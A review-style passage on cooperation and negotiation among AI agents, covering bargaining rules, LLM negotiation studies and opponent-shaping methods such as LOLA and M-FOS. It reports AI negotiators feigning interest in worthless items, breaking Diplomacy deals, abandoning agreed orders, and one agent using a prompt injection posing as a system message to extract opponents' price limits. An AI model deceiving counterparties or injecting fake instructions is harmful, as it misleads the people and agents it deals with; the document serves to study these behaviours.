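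After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted. GPT-4o's response varied with the number of players. It switched permanently in every four-player trial, but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players.

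El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see, this time without a liar. When agents knew that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent when they knew that everyone could see everything. When the researchers imposed the same limit without telling them, the agents cooperated in every round. The researchers suggest that the agents became wary once they knew that they could not see some players' intentions.

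Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the instructions. The version that did not mention the limit also left out the number of players, and it raised cooperation from 70 to 100 per cent even when every agent could see every message. But wording cannot easily explain the drop from 70 to 5 per cent, because in both conditions the researchers told the agents what they could see. The agents that were not told this trusted the words they received and did not allow for the player whose word was missing.

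## How do agents with their own payoffs learn to negotiate?

Negotiating agents have to find an agreement that leaves them both better off and decide how to split the gain. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, everyone preferred the same agreement, so one word was enough. When the tyre maker and its subcontractor haggle over a price, many prices may suit both, but they rank those prices in opposite orders. Each can gain by holding out for a better price, but if both hold out too long, they lose a deal that both wanted.

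### Rules for dividing the gain

Suppose agents A and B must divide four peppers and four cherries. A values a pepper at 5 points and a cherry at 3, while B values them at 1 and 2. If they cannot agree, both get nothing. The table shows how they would divide the items under four common rules.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total (utilitarian) | everything | nothing | 32, 0 | 32 |
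| Highest product (Nash) | 4 peppers | 4 cherries | 20, 8 | 28 |
| Highest minimum (egalitarian) | 2 peppers | 2 peppers, 4 cherries | 10, 10 | 20 |
| Half of each pile | 2 peppers, 2 cherries | 2 peppers, 2 cherries | 16, 6 | 22 |

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the payoffs from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are what the agents get if they fail to agree. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, which rules out giving everything to A. It is 160 for the Nash division, compared with 100 when the payoffs are equal.

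The disagreement payoffs matter because an agent with a good alternative can ask for more. If B could get 6 points by walking away, the Nash solution would give B one of the peppers as well as the cherries. The payoffs would then be 15 and 9, and the product of the gains over the disagreement payoffs would be 15 × 3 = 45, compared with 20 × 2 = 40 for the old division.

The Nash solution also does not depend on the units each agent uses to measure its payoff. If B's designer multiplied all of B's values by three, the Nash division would stay the same, but the utilitarian rule would now give B the cherries. This is a practical advantage when different companies build the agents, since their reward scales may be unrelated.

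Halving each pile is the only one of the four divisions that could be changed to benefit both agents. The Nash division would give A 4 more points and B 2 more. The other three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither agent could get more points without the other getting fewer.

### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two agents can each follow a reasonable rule and still fail to cooperate because their rules differ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. Battle of the sexes is a simple case. In the version with payoffs of 2 and 1, the players can toss a coin that both can see and go to the concert it selects. Each then expects a payoff of 1.5, which would satisfy any rule that treats the two players alike.

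In an asymmetric version of the game, the coin toss is no longer the obvious answer.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach together gives the highest total payoff, 5. Going to Stravinsky together is best for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone, so the Nash solution is to toss the coin.

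Suppose one company trains its agent to maximise the total payoff and another trains its agent to maximise the lower of the two payoffs. Each agent would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself. But when paired with each other, they go to different concerts in every round and get nothing, even though neither agent is selfish.

Stastny and colleagues tested how often this happens with two algorithms designed to produce cooperation. They compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they meet separately trained ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents usually still cooperated in cross-play. In two asymmetric bargaining problems, cross-play results were slightly worse than self-play results when the agents had the same standard of fairness and much worse when they had different ones. An algorithm with no explicit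 standard also did worse in cross-play, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

In one of the bargaining problems, a variant of the Coin Game, the agents earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more from these coins. The payoffs are more equal if the other agent sometimes takes a coin for itself. Each agent cooperated until it detected a departure from its own idea of cooperation, which it then punished. An agent that wanted the highest total could therefore mistake its partner's attempt at equality for cheating.

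A score of 0 means the negotiation broke down, and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the standards. Two agents that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and two that also cared about equality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. This is probably because the agents clash only when each one's standard favours itself. If each standard favours the other agent, both concede more than their partner asks for.

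Stastny and colleagues then let agents accept more than one standard. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks a new one at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

But a flexible agent always ends up following the standard of a partner that accepts only one. In the asymmetric concert game, the player that prefers Bach eventually earns 4 per round if it insists on Bach with a flexible partner, and an average of 3 if it is flexible too. If its partner insists on Stravinsky, it earns 2 by being flexible and 0 by insisting on Bach. Each player therefore wants to insist as long as the other gives way, so they face another bargaining problem over which of them will be flexible.

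The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs. In most negotiations they don't, and each has a reason to misrepresent its own.

### Learning to haggle

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to negotiate in English, using 5,808 dialogues between people. Two parties divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each party values the items differently and cannot see the other's values, but the full set is worth 10 points to each. If they cannot agree, both get nothing.

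A network that only imitated the dialogues wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues improved it with reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, the network practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its own score. They kept the copy fixed because the agents' language drifted away from English when both learned. In planning, the agent considered ten candidate messages before sending one, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and chose the one with the highest average score.

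With both methods, the agent beat the imitator 8.3 points to 4.2 on average. It did less well against people, who were told they were talking to another person.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The toughest agent had learned to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on the imitator because the imitator seldom walked away. Against people, the toughest agent got 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with the imitator's 6.2. But many people preferred getting nothing to giving in, so its overall average was slightly lower. The combined score of agent and person was 8.8 with the toughest agent, down from 10.5 with the imitator.

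Some agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent got all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training dialogues were generally honest. The agents found it because giving up a worthless item looks like a concession but doesn't lower their score.

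### Promises in Diplomacy

A division took effect as soon as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators agreed on it. In the board game Diplomacy, agreements are promises about future moves. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. A player usually needs allies to advance, but the rules allow an ally to attack.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that used a formal protocol, rather than ordinary language, to agree on limits to each other's next moves. An agent chose a deal by simulating how the game might continue under different agreements and comparing the results using the Nash bargaining solution. Agents that could make deals beat those that could not.

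Kramár and colleagues then added agents that made deals and broke them when it was to their advantage. These agents did better than the honest ones, so the researchers tried two defences. In the first, an agent stopped making deals with anyone who had broken an agreement with it. In the second, it changed its goal and tried to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. Both defences reduced the advantage of breaking deals, the second more than the first.

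*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes CICERO, a system from Meta that negotiated with people in ordinary language. A planning module predicted what the other players would do, then chose moves for CICERO and moves to suggest to its partner. A separate language model wrote messages to fit that plan, whereas current language models often decide what to propose and word the proposal at the same time. In 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

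### Solving the problem alone but not together

Language models often miss the best joint plan when they negotiate, even if each could find it alone. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game where two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a shared pool. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects, such as one that turns 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points.

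In each of four rounds, the agents can send up to five messages each before placing their orders simultaneously. They don't have to order what they agreed on. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither gets any points for that round.

Yao and colleagues measured goal conflict by dividing the best possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. Suppose each of two agents could earn 100 alone. At a ratio of 1.0, they can earn 200 together, so their goals are fully compatible. At 0.8 they can earn 160. At 0.5 they can earn only 100, and once they reach that total, one can gain only if the other loses.

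The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six pairings. They varied whether the agents kept the same partner and whether the projects changed between rounds. They also ran a smaller set of games without messages, in which each model played with a copy of itself. The table compares these games with the ones in which copies could send messages.

| Goal conflict | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Orders within supply, silent | Orders within supply, talking |
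|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None (1.0) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talking helped even when the agents' goals were compatible, because several plans could satisfy both agents and they had to choose the same one. But the agents still reached the best joint reward in only 70.2 per cent of those rounds, and in 33.0 per cent of rounds with strong conflict.

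Poor individual reasoning does not explain this shortfall, because Yao and colleagues used only scenarios in which every model, working alone and able to see both agents' projects, had found the best joint plan on its first attempt. Pairs of models still often failed to agree on that plan or carry it out.

The paper identifies four ways this happened. The first is a lack of shared history. When one agent's memory of earlier rounds was erased, as if a new partner had arrived, pairs involving GPT-5 mini or Qwen reached the best result 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points less often, respectively. Claude Sonnet did slightly better with its memory erased, perhaps because it usually used all its messages instead of deciding early.

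Agents also stuck to early plans, a pattern Yao and colleagues call "stubborn anchoring". They nearly always changed their orders after exceeding the supply, since the mistake was obvious, but they repeated their orders 29.2 per cent of the time after a round that earned only some of the possible points. They did this more often when their goals were compatible, probably because the result already seemed good enough.

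In 12.5 per cent of rounds, the agents split a material equally without asking whether both needed it equally. About half of these rounds fell short of the best result. In those, the agents could have found a better division by explaining which materials their projects needed.

Finally, agents did not always keep their agreements. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then calculated its order from scratch as if the conversation had not happened. At other times, it noticed a more profitable order and dropped the agreement. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it marked agreements as abandoned in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply. They call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that the agent did not connect the quantities it had agreed to with the order it was placing. This may not explain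 the cases in which the agent noticed a more profitable order, since it may have chosen to break the agreement.

These four patterns cover only some of the rounds that fell short. Most were either first rounds, in which the agents had no history, or later rounds in which they changed their orders and still missed the best result.

To test whether hidden information was the cause, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects before they talked. Joint efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, and wasteful equal splits became much rarer. But the agents reached the best result no more often than before, and they abandoned agreements almost as often. Stubborn anchoring, in which agents settle on a plan early and keep it, rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent.

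When agents' goals conflict strongly, they may fall short of the highest total score partly by choice, because an agent that cares only about its own points has no reason to maximize the total. Yao and colleagues could not tell such choices from misunderstandings. The evidence of failed coordination is clearest when goals are compatible, because the best joint plan then also gives each agent its own maximum.

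The agents were also poor at sharing gains over time. When a plan favours one side, agents can compromise by taking turns to benefit, but the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3 per cent of the time. It changed after every round in just 2.2 per cent of four-round games.

### Who gets the better deal?

Language models can be strong negotiators. *PieArena* (2026), which tests them on cases from business-school courses, found that several matched or beat top students. When two models bargain with each other, the result depends heavily on which models they are.

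The largest comparison of models is *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale study in which five models from 2025 bought and sold products in 15,000 simulated negotiations. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. If the maximum is $100 and the minimum is $60, a deal creates a gain of $40. At a price of $70, the buyer gets $30 of that gain, or three quarters. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself. The table shows each model's average share of the gain when it reached a deal.

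| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to sellers naming the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then gave up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin above that minimum each round, the fastest rate of any seller. A seller with a minimum of $100 that followed these averages would open at $304 and then drop to about $192.

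Even with such demands, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got the smallest share of the gain and reached the fewest deals, 86.4 per cent compared with o3's 98.0 per cent. The study tested only five models, so it cannot show how much of this was due to bargaining style and how much to o3 being a more capable model overall.

In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent.

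Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen models to bargain. Training them to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled their share of the gain, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the number of deals back up but lost part of the extra share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad price. Lewis and colleagues' agents had instead become tougher and reached fewer deals with people. Agents trained on their own payoff can therefore learn different bargaining styles, depending partly on how the reward treats a failed negotiation and how readily the training partner walks away.

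Instructions can matter as well. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents played about 180,000 negotiations over sales, rental contracts and jobs. The researchers used a language model to rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in the rental and job negotiations they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got more from their deals but ended more negotiations without one. An agent told to win by "ruthless tactics" did poorly because others kept walking away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

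This finding can be reconciled with the Yale results, in which the most aggressive opening offers were associated with the most deals, because the two studies measured different things. Vaccaro and colleagues rated the manner that the instructions asked for, while Bergemann and colleagues measured prices, and an agent can ask for a high price politely. One successful entry in the competition had instructions to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. o3 also wasn't a ruthless negotiator, since it made large concessions after its high opening price.

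Another successful agent used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their limits. It sent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation, asking the opponent to list its offers from opening to final and promising that the answers would stay private. This works because a language model may not distinguish its operator's instructions from text that an opponent has written. In the standard theory of cheap talk, a receiver can always ignore a message, but these opponents sometimes obeyed it.

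People may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

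The participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up, had agents trade books on behalf of employees. It again found that the choice of model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what the employees liked. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched the employee's 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

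An agent can also win a concession and still fail its owner. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

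## Can self-interested agents learn to reciprocate?

If the tyre maker and its subcontractor expect to do business again, each has a reason to treat the other well, because the other can respond next time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can make cooperation the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. But independent learners rarely discover this. Punishing a defector helps only if the defector learns from it, and an independent learner ignores the other agent's learning.

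### What repetition changes

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain cooperation if γ is at least 1/2, whether γ is the discount factor or the probability of another round. A player that always cooperates can expect a total of 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ). One that defects from the start gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 1/2, both totals are 4.

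The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so the threshold for γ is again 1/2. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium for any γ, and there are infinitely many others.

Whether a learner finds the cooperative equilibrium depends on how its partner behaves while it is learning. With these payoffs, an act of cooperation always costs the player 1 and gives the partner 2. Let c be the probability that the partner cooperates after the player has cooperated, and d the probability that it cooperates after the player has defected. Cooperating now costs 1 and brings in an extra 2γ(c − d) in the next round, so it pays only if

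c − d > 1/(2γ)

For tit-for-tat, c − d is 1. An untrained partner is seldom that responsive. If γ is 0.96 and c and d are random numbers between 0 and 1, c − d is large enough for cooperation to be the better choice only about 11 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the learner does better by defecting.

The partner has no incentive to become more responsive either. The same formula applies to its choices, so its gradient makes it cooperate either more after both of the player's moves or less after both. Moving towards tit-for-tat would mean cooperating more after the player cooperates and less after the player defects, which helps the partner only by changing what the player learns.

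In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of independent learners with γ = 0.96 and exact gradients. On the scale used here, which adds 3 to each of the paper's payoffs, the learners ended up with 1.02 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

### Learning with the other agent's learning in mind

Foerster and colleagues proposed that each agent should consider how its own policy affects the other's next learning step. Their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), was the first of a family of methods called opponent shaping.

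Take the simplest case, in which each player's policy is a single number, p for the first player and q for the second, and their expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂. A naive learner, meaning one that treats its opponent's policy as fixed, would change q by

Δq = η · ∂V₂/∂q

where η is the size of its learning step. LOLA has the first player maximise its payoff after this step instead of its current payoff. For a small step, that payoff is approximately

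V₁(p, q + Δq) ≈ V₁(p, q) + Δq · ∂V₁/∂q

Substituting Δq and taking the gradient in p, with ∂V₁/∂q held fixed, gives the LOLA update with step size α:

change in p = α · [ ∂V₁/∂p + η · (∂V₁/∂q) · (∂²V₂/∂p∂q) ]

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient that an independent learner would follow. The second, the shaping term, is the product of two quantities. One is how much the first player gains when q rises, and the other is how much a change in p would push the second player towards raising q.

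In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player's expected payoff is V₂ = 1 − q + 2p, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second players cooperate. The derivative with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so nothing the first player does can make defection less attractive to the second. This means ∂²V₂/∂p∂q = 0 and the shaping term vanishes, so two LOLA agents would learn to defect just as naive learners do.

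This isn't true of every one-shot game. In the stag hunt, the second player's gradient is 4p − 3, so the first player can make hunting more attractive to the second by hunting more often. The bracket in the LOLA update becomes 4q − 3 + 16ηp. At p = q = 0.5, this is −1 + 8η, which is positive if η is above 1/8. A pair that would otherwise have learned to forage then starts moving towards hunting.

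To shape a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, a player needs later rounds in which to respond. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability c after the second has cooperated and d after it has defected, while the second cooperates with probability q in every round. In a long game, the average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 1 − [cq + d(1 − q)] + 2q

V₂ = 1 − q + 2[cq + d(1 − q)]

The second player's gradient is now −1 + 2(c − d), which the first player can change. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, a naive first player has a gradient of −0.5 in both c and d and lowers both. A LOLA agent's gradients are −0.5 + 4η for c and −0.5 − 4η for d. If η is above 1/8, it starts to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, moving towards tit-for-tat. Once c − d exceeds 1/2, the second player gains by cooperating.

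Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned 1.94 per round, or 1.83 when they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. In a separate test, a LOLA agent earned 1.72 against a naive learner, which earned 1.46. An agent therefore did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method its opponent used.

Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in the Coin Game. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. The figure fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves instead of reading its parameters.

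### When both agents expect to lead

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

LOLA agents can do very badly against each other in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a driver gains 1 by going straight while the other swerves, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA agents tended to go straight. They averaged 0.94 against naive learners, who learned to swerve, but −85.96 against other LOLA agents.

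An obvious fix is for each agent to assume that the other also uses LOLA, but this leads to an endless chain of assumptions about each other, and the resulting updates may never settle. Willi and colleagues avoided this by training a pair of neural networks to predict both agents' updates, so that each update is correct given the other.

Their method converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA and found solutions with a high total payoff, but it did not learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still push agents away from stable solutions, a fault of LOLA that earlier researchers had blamed on its inconsistency. Stable opponent shaping deals with that fault more directly. *LOQA* (2024) describes it as a blend of LOLA and a more stable variant that has strong convergence guarantees.

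### Longer horizons and extortion

Lu and colleagues' M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping) accounts for a whole series of the opponent's learning steps, whereas LOLA accounts for only the next one. M-FOS treats the learning process as a larger game. In each step of this game, the agent chooses a policy, plays a full episode with it, and receives the episode's payoff as its reward. The opponent then learns from the episode before the next step begins. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent over 100 such steps, without derivatives of the opponent's learning rule.

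The table shows each method's average payoff per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again converted to the payoffs used here.

| Method | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.02 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| LOLA | 1.70 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | 2.49 | 2.27 | 1.99 |

M-FOS scored higher against each of the other two methods than it would have from mutual cooperation, and both of them scored lower than they would have from mutual defection. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, it exploited LOLA, but when they used a standard gradient method, it cooperated with LOLA.

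Part of what M-FOS learned resembles the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such a strategy forces the two players' payoffs into a fixed relationship that favours the extortioner. For example, a player could cooperate with probability 0.8 after its opponent has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the long-run payoffs are

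extortioner: 1 + 1.2q

opponent: 1 + 0.6q

Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains twice as much as its opponent. The opponent still maximizes its own score by always cooperating, which gives it 1.6 per round and the extortioner 2.2. It could do better only by refusing to cooperate until the extortioner changed its strategy. A naive learner never tries this because it treats the other agent's policy as fixed.

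This kind of extortion cannot push an opponent's payoff below 1, since the opponent can always defect. M-FOS, however, pushed a naive learner's payoff below 1 by changing its policy faster than the learner could adapt. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and defection.

M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after a training schedule that began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

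### Reducing shaping to a cheap rule

The computation needed for a LOLA update grows with the square of the number of parameters in the agent's network, which rules out large models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found an update that needs much less computation by assuming that opponents choose actions with high expected payoffs more often.

Their rule uses advantages. The advantage of an action is how much more an agent can expect after taking it than it could expect on average in that situation. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

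A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the first agent so far. If it has gone well, the rule reinforces actions that help the other agent. If it has gone badly, the rule reinforces actions that hurt it.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner, with β = 2 and γ close to 1. If the sum over past rounds is +0.5, the total is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the sum is −0.5, the total is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and cooperation becomes less likely.

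In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced policies close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a similar product of the two agents' advantages, under certain conditions on how the policies are represented. The extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so the rule does not push agents away from cooperation once they have reached it, or away from permanent mutual defection.

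These results may be hard for others to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran earlier shaping methods with the original authors' settings before comparing them. They could not reproduce the results of Advantage Alignment or its predecessor, LOQA, so they left both out of the comparison.

### Why extortioners end up cooperating

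Agents that learn to exploit others have no obvious reason to cooperate when they meet. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced how such agents come to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They call an agent learning-aware if it can observe others learning over many episodes and takes that learning into account.

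Learning-aware agents that met only naive learners learned to extort them, even if they had started by always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The example above suggests that this happened because an agent gains by cooperating more with an extortioner. Against a player that cooperates with probability 0.8 after cooperation and never after defection, each act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and then raises it by 1.6 on average.

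But a group of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. They never faced a naive learner, so they never learned how their behaviour could change what another agent learned. In mixed groups, playing against naive learners led the learning-aware agents to stop defecting, and playing against each other led them to go beyond extortion.

This account also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. After one or a few simulated learning steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, which is also trying to extort. After 20 steps, it has become easy to extort, and Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents looking that far ahead tried to extort each other and earned little.

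They also developed a training method that needs no access to the other agent's parameters. A single network reads a history spanning many episodes and infers how the other agent is learning. The method corrects an error in how M-FOS weighs present and future payoffs. Learners usually update from a batch of B games at once, so an action in one game has only 1/B of the influence on the update, but the update affects all B games that follow. M-FOS therefore gives the current game B times too much weight relative to later ones. When the researchers trained their network with the M-FOS rule, every agent in the group defected, but with their own rule, the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other.

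The method also worked in a small two-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup. The learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and fired at each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. With naive partners, they left more of the cleaning to the partner, but the partner still earned more than it did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods.

### Cooperation without a special learning rule

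All these methods give agents a special way to account for the other agent's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) showed that agents can learn to cooperate without this if their training partners are varied enough.

Their agents are small recurrent networks that read the history of the current game and choose the next move. Each game is 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces.

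The researchers tried two training methods. In the first, each agent learned independently using A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The second, predictive policy improvement, trained a network to predict the moves and payoffs in a game. Before each move, the agent used this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favoured the action with the better simulated result. The researchers added these games to the training data and retrained the network.

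With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average across 10 random seeds. Weis and colleagues then reproduced this process step by step.

1. **Adapting within a game.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the first rounds and then switch to the best response. Its network weights did not change during a game, so this adaptation relied entirely on what it had observed in that game.
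2. **Being extorted.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's habit of adapting, and drew it into cooperating on unfair terms. In the payoffs used here, the new agent earned about 1.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and about 2.25 with A2C.
3. **Extorting each other.** They paired two extortioners and let both continue to learn. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced this, until both cooperated. With A2C, pairs at first moved towards cooperation too, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

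A learning agent in the mixed group therefore plays both roles that Meulemans and colleagues had assigned to different agents. It adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, and its weights change slowly over many games in response to how other agents adapt.

Two variations of the experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner, without the fixed strategies, so they had no reason to learn to adapt to different opponents. In the other, the researchers kept the mixed group but told each agent its opponent's identity at the start of the game, including the exact probabilities if the opponent was a fixed strategy. An agent with this information does not need to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves, so the opponent has less opportunity to influence the agent by moving differently.

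The variations are good evidence that adapting within the game makes cooperation possible. But the experiment covers only one game, with two players and two actions. In larger groups, punishing a defector may also hurt agents that cooperated, and in more complex environments, an agent may have trouble recognising a defection. Weis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the approach could extend to large language models, which already adapt to their input and are trained on varied data.

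### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models start with some tendency to cooperate, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-weight models on social dilemmas by having each play against itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted towards defecting.

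The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent first draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Their combined score is highest when the agent with the winning hand gets all the coins. After ordinary training, the agents told each other their hands honestly, then both asked for all ten coins.

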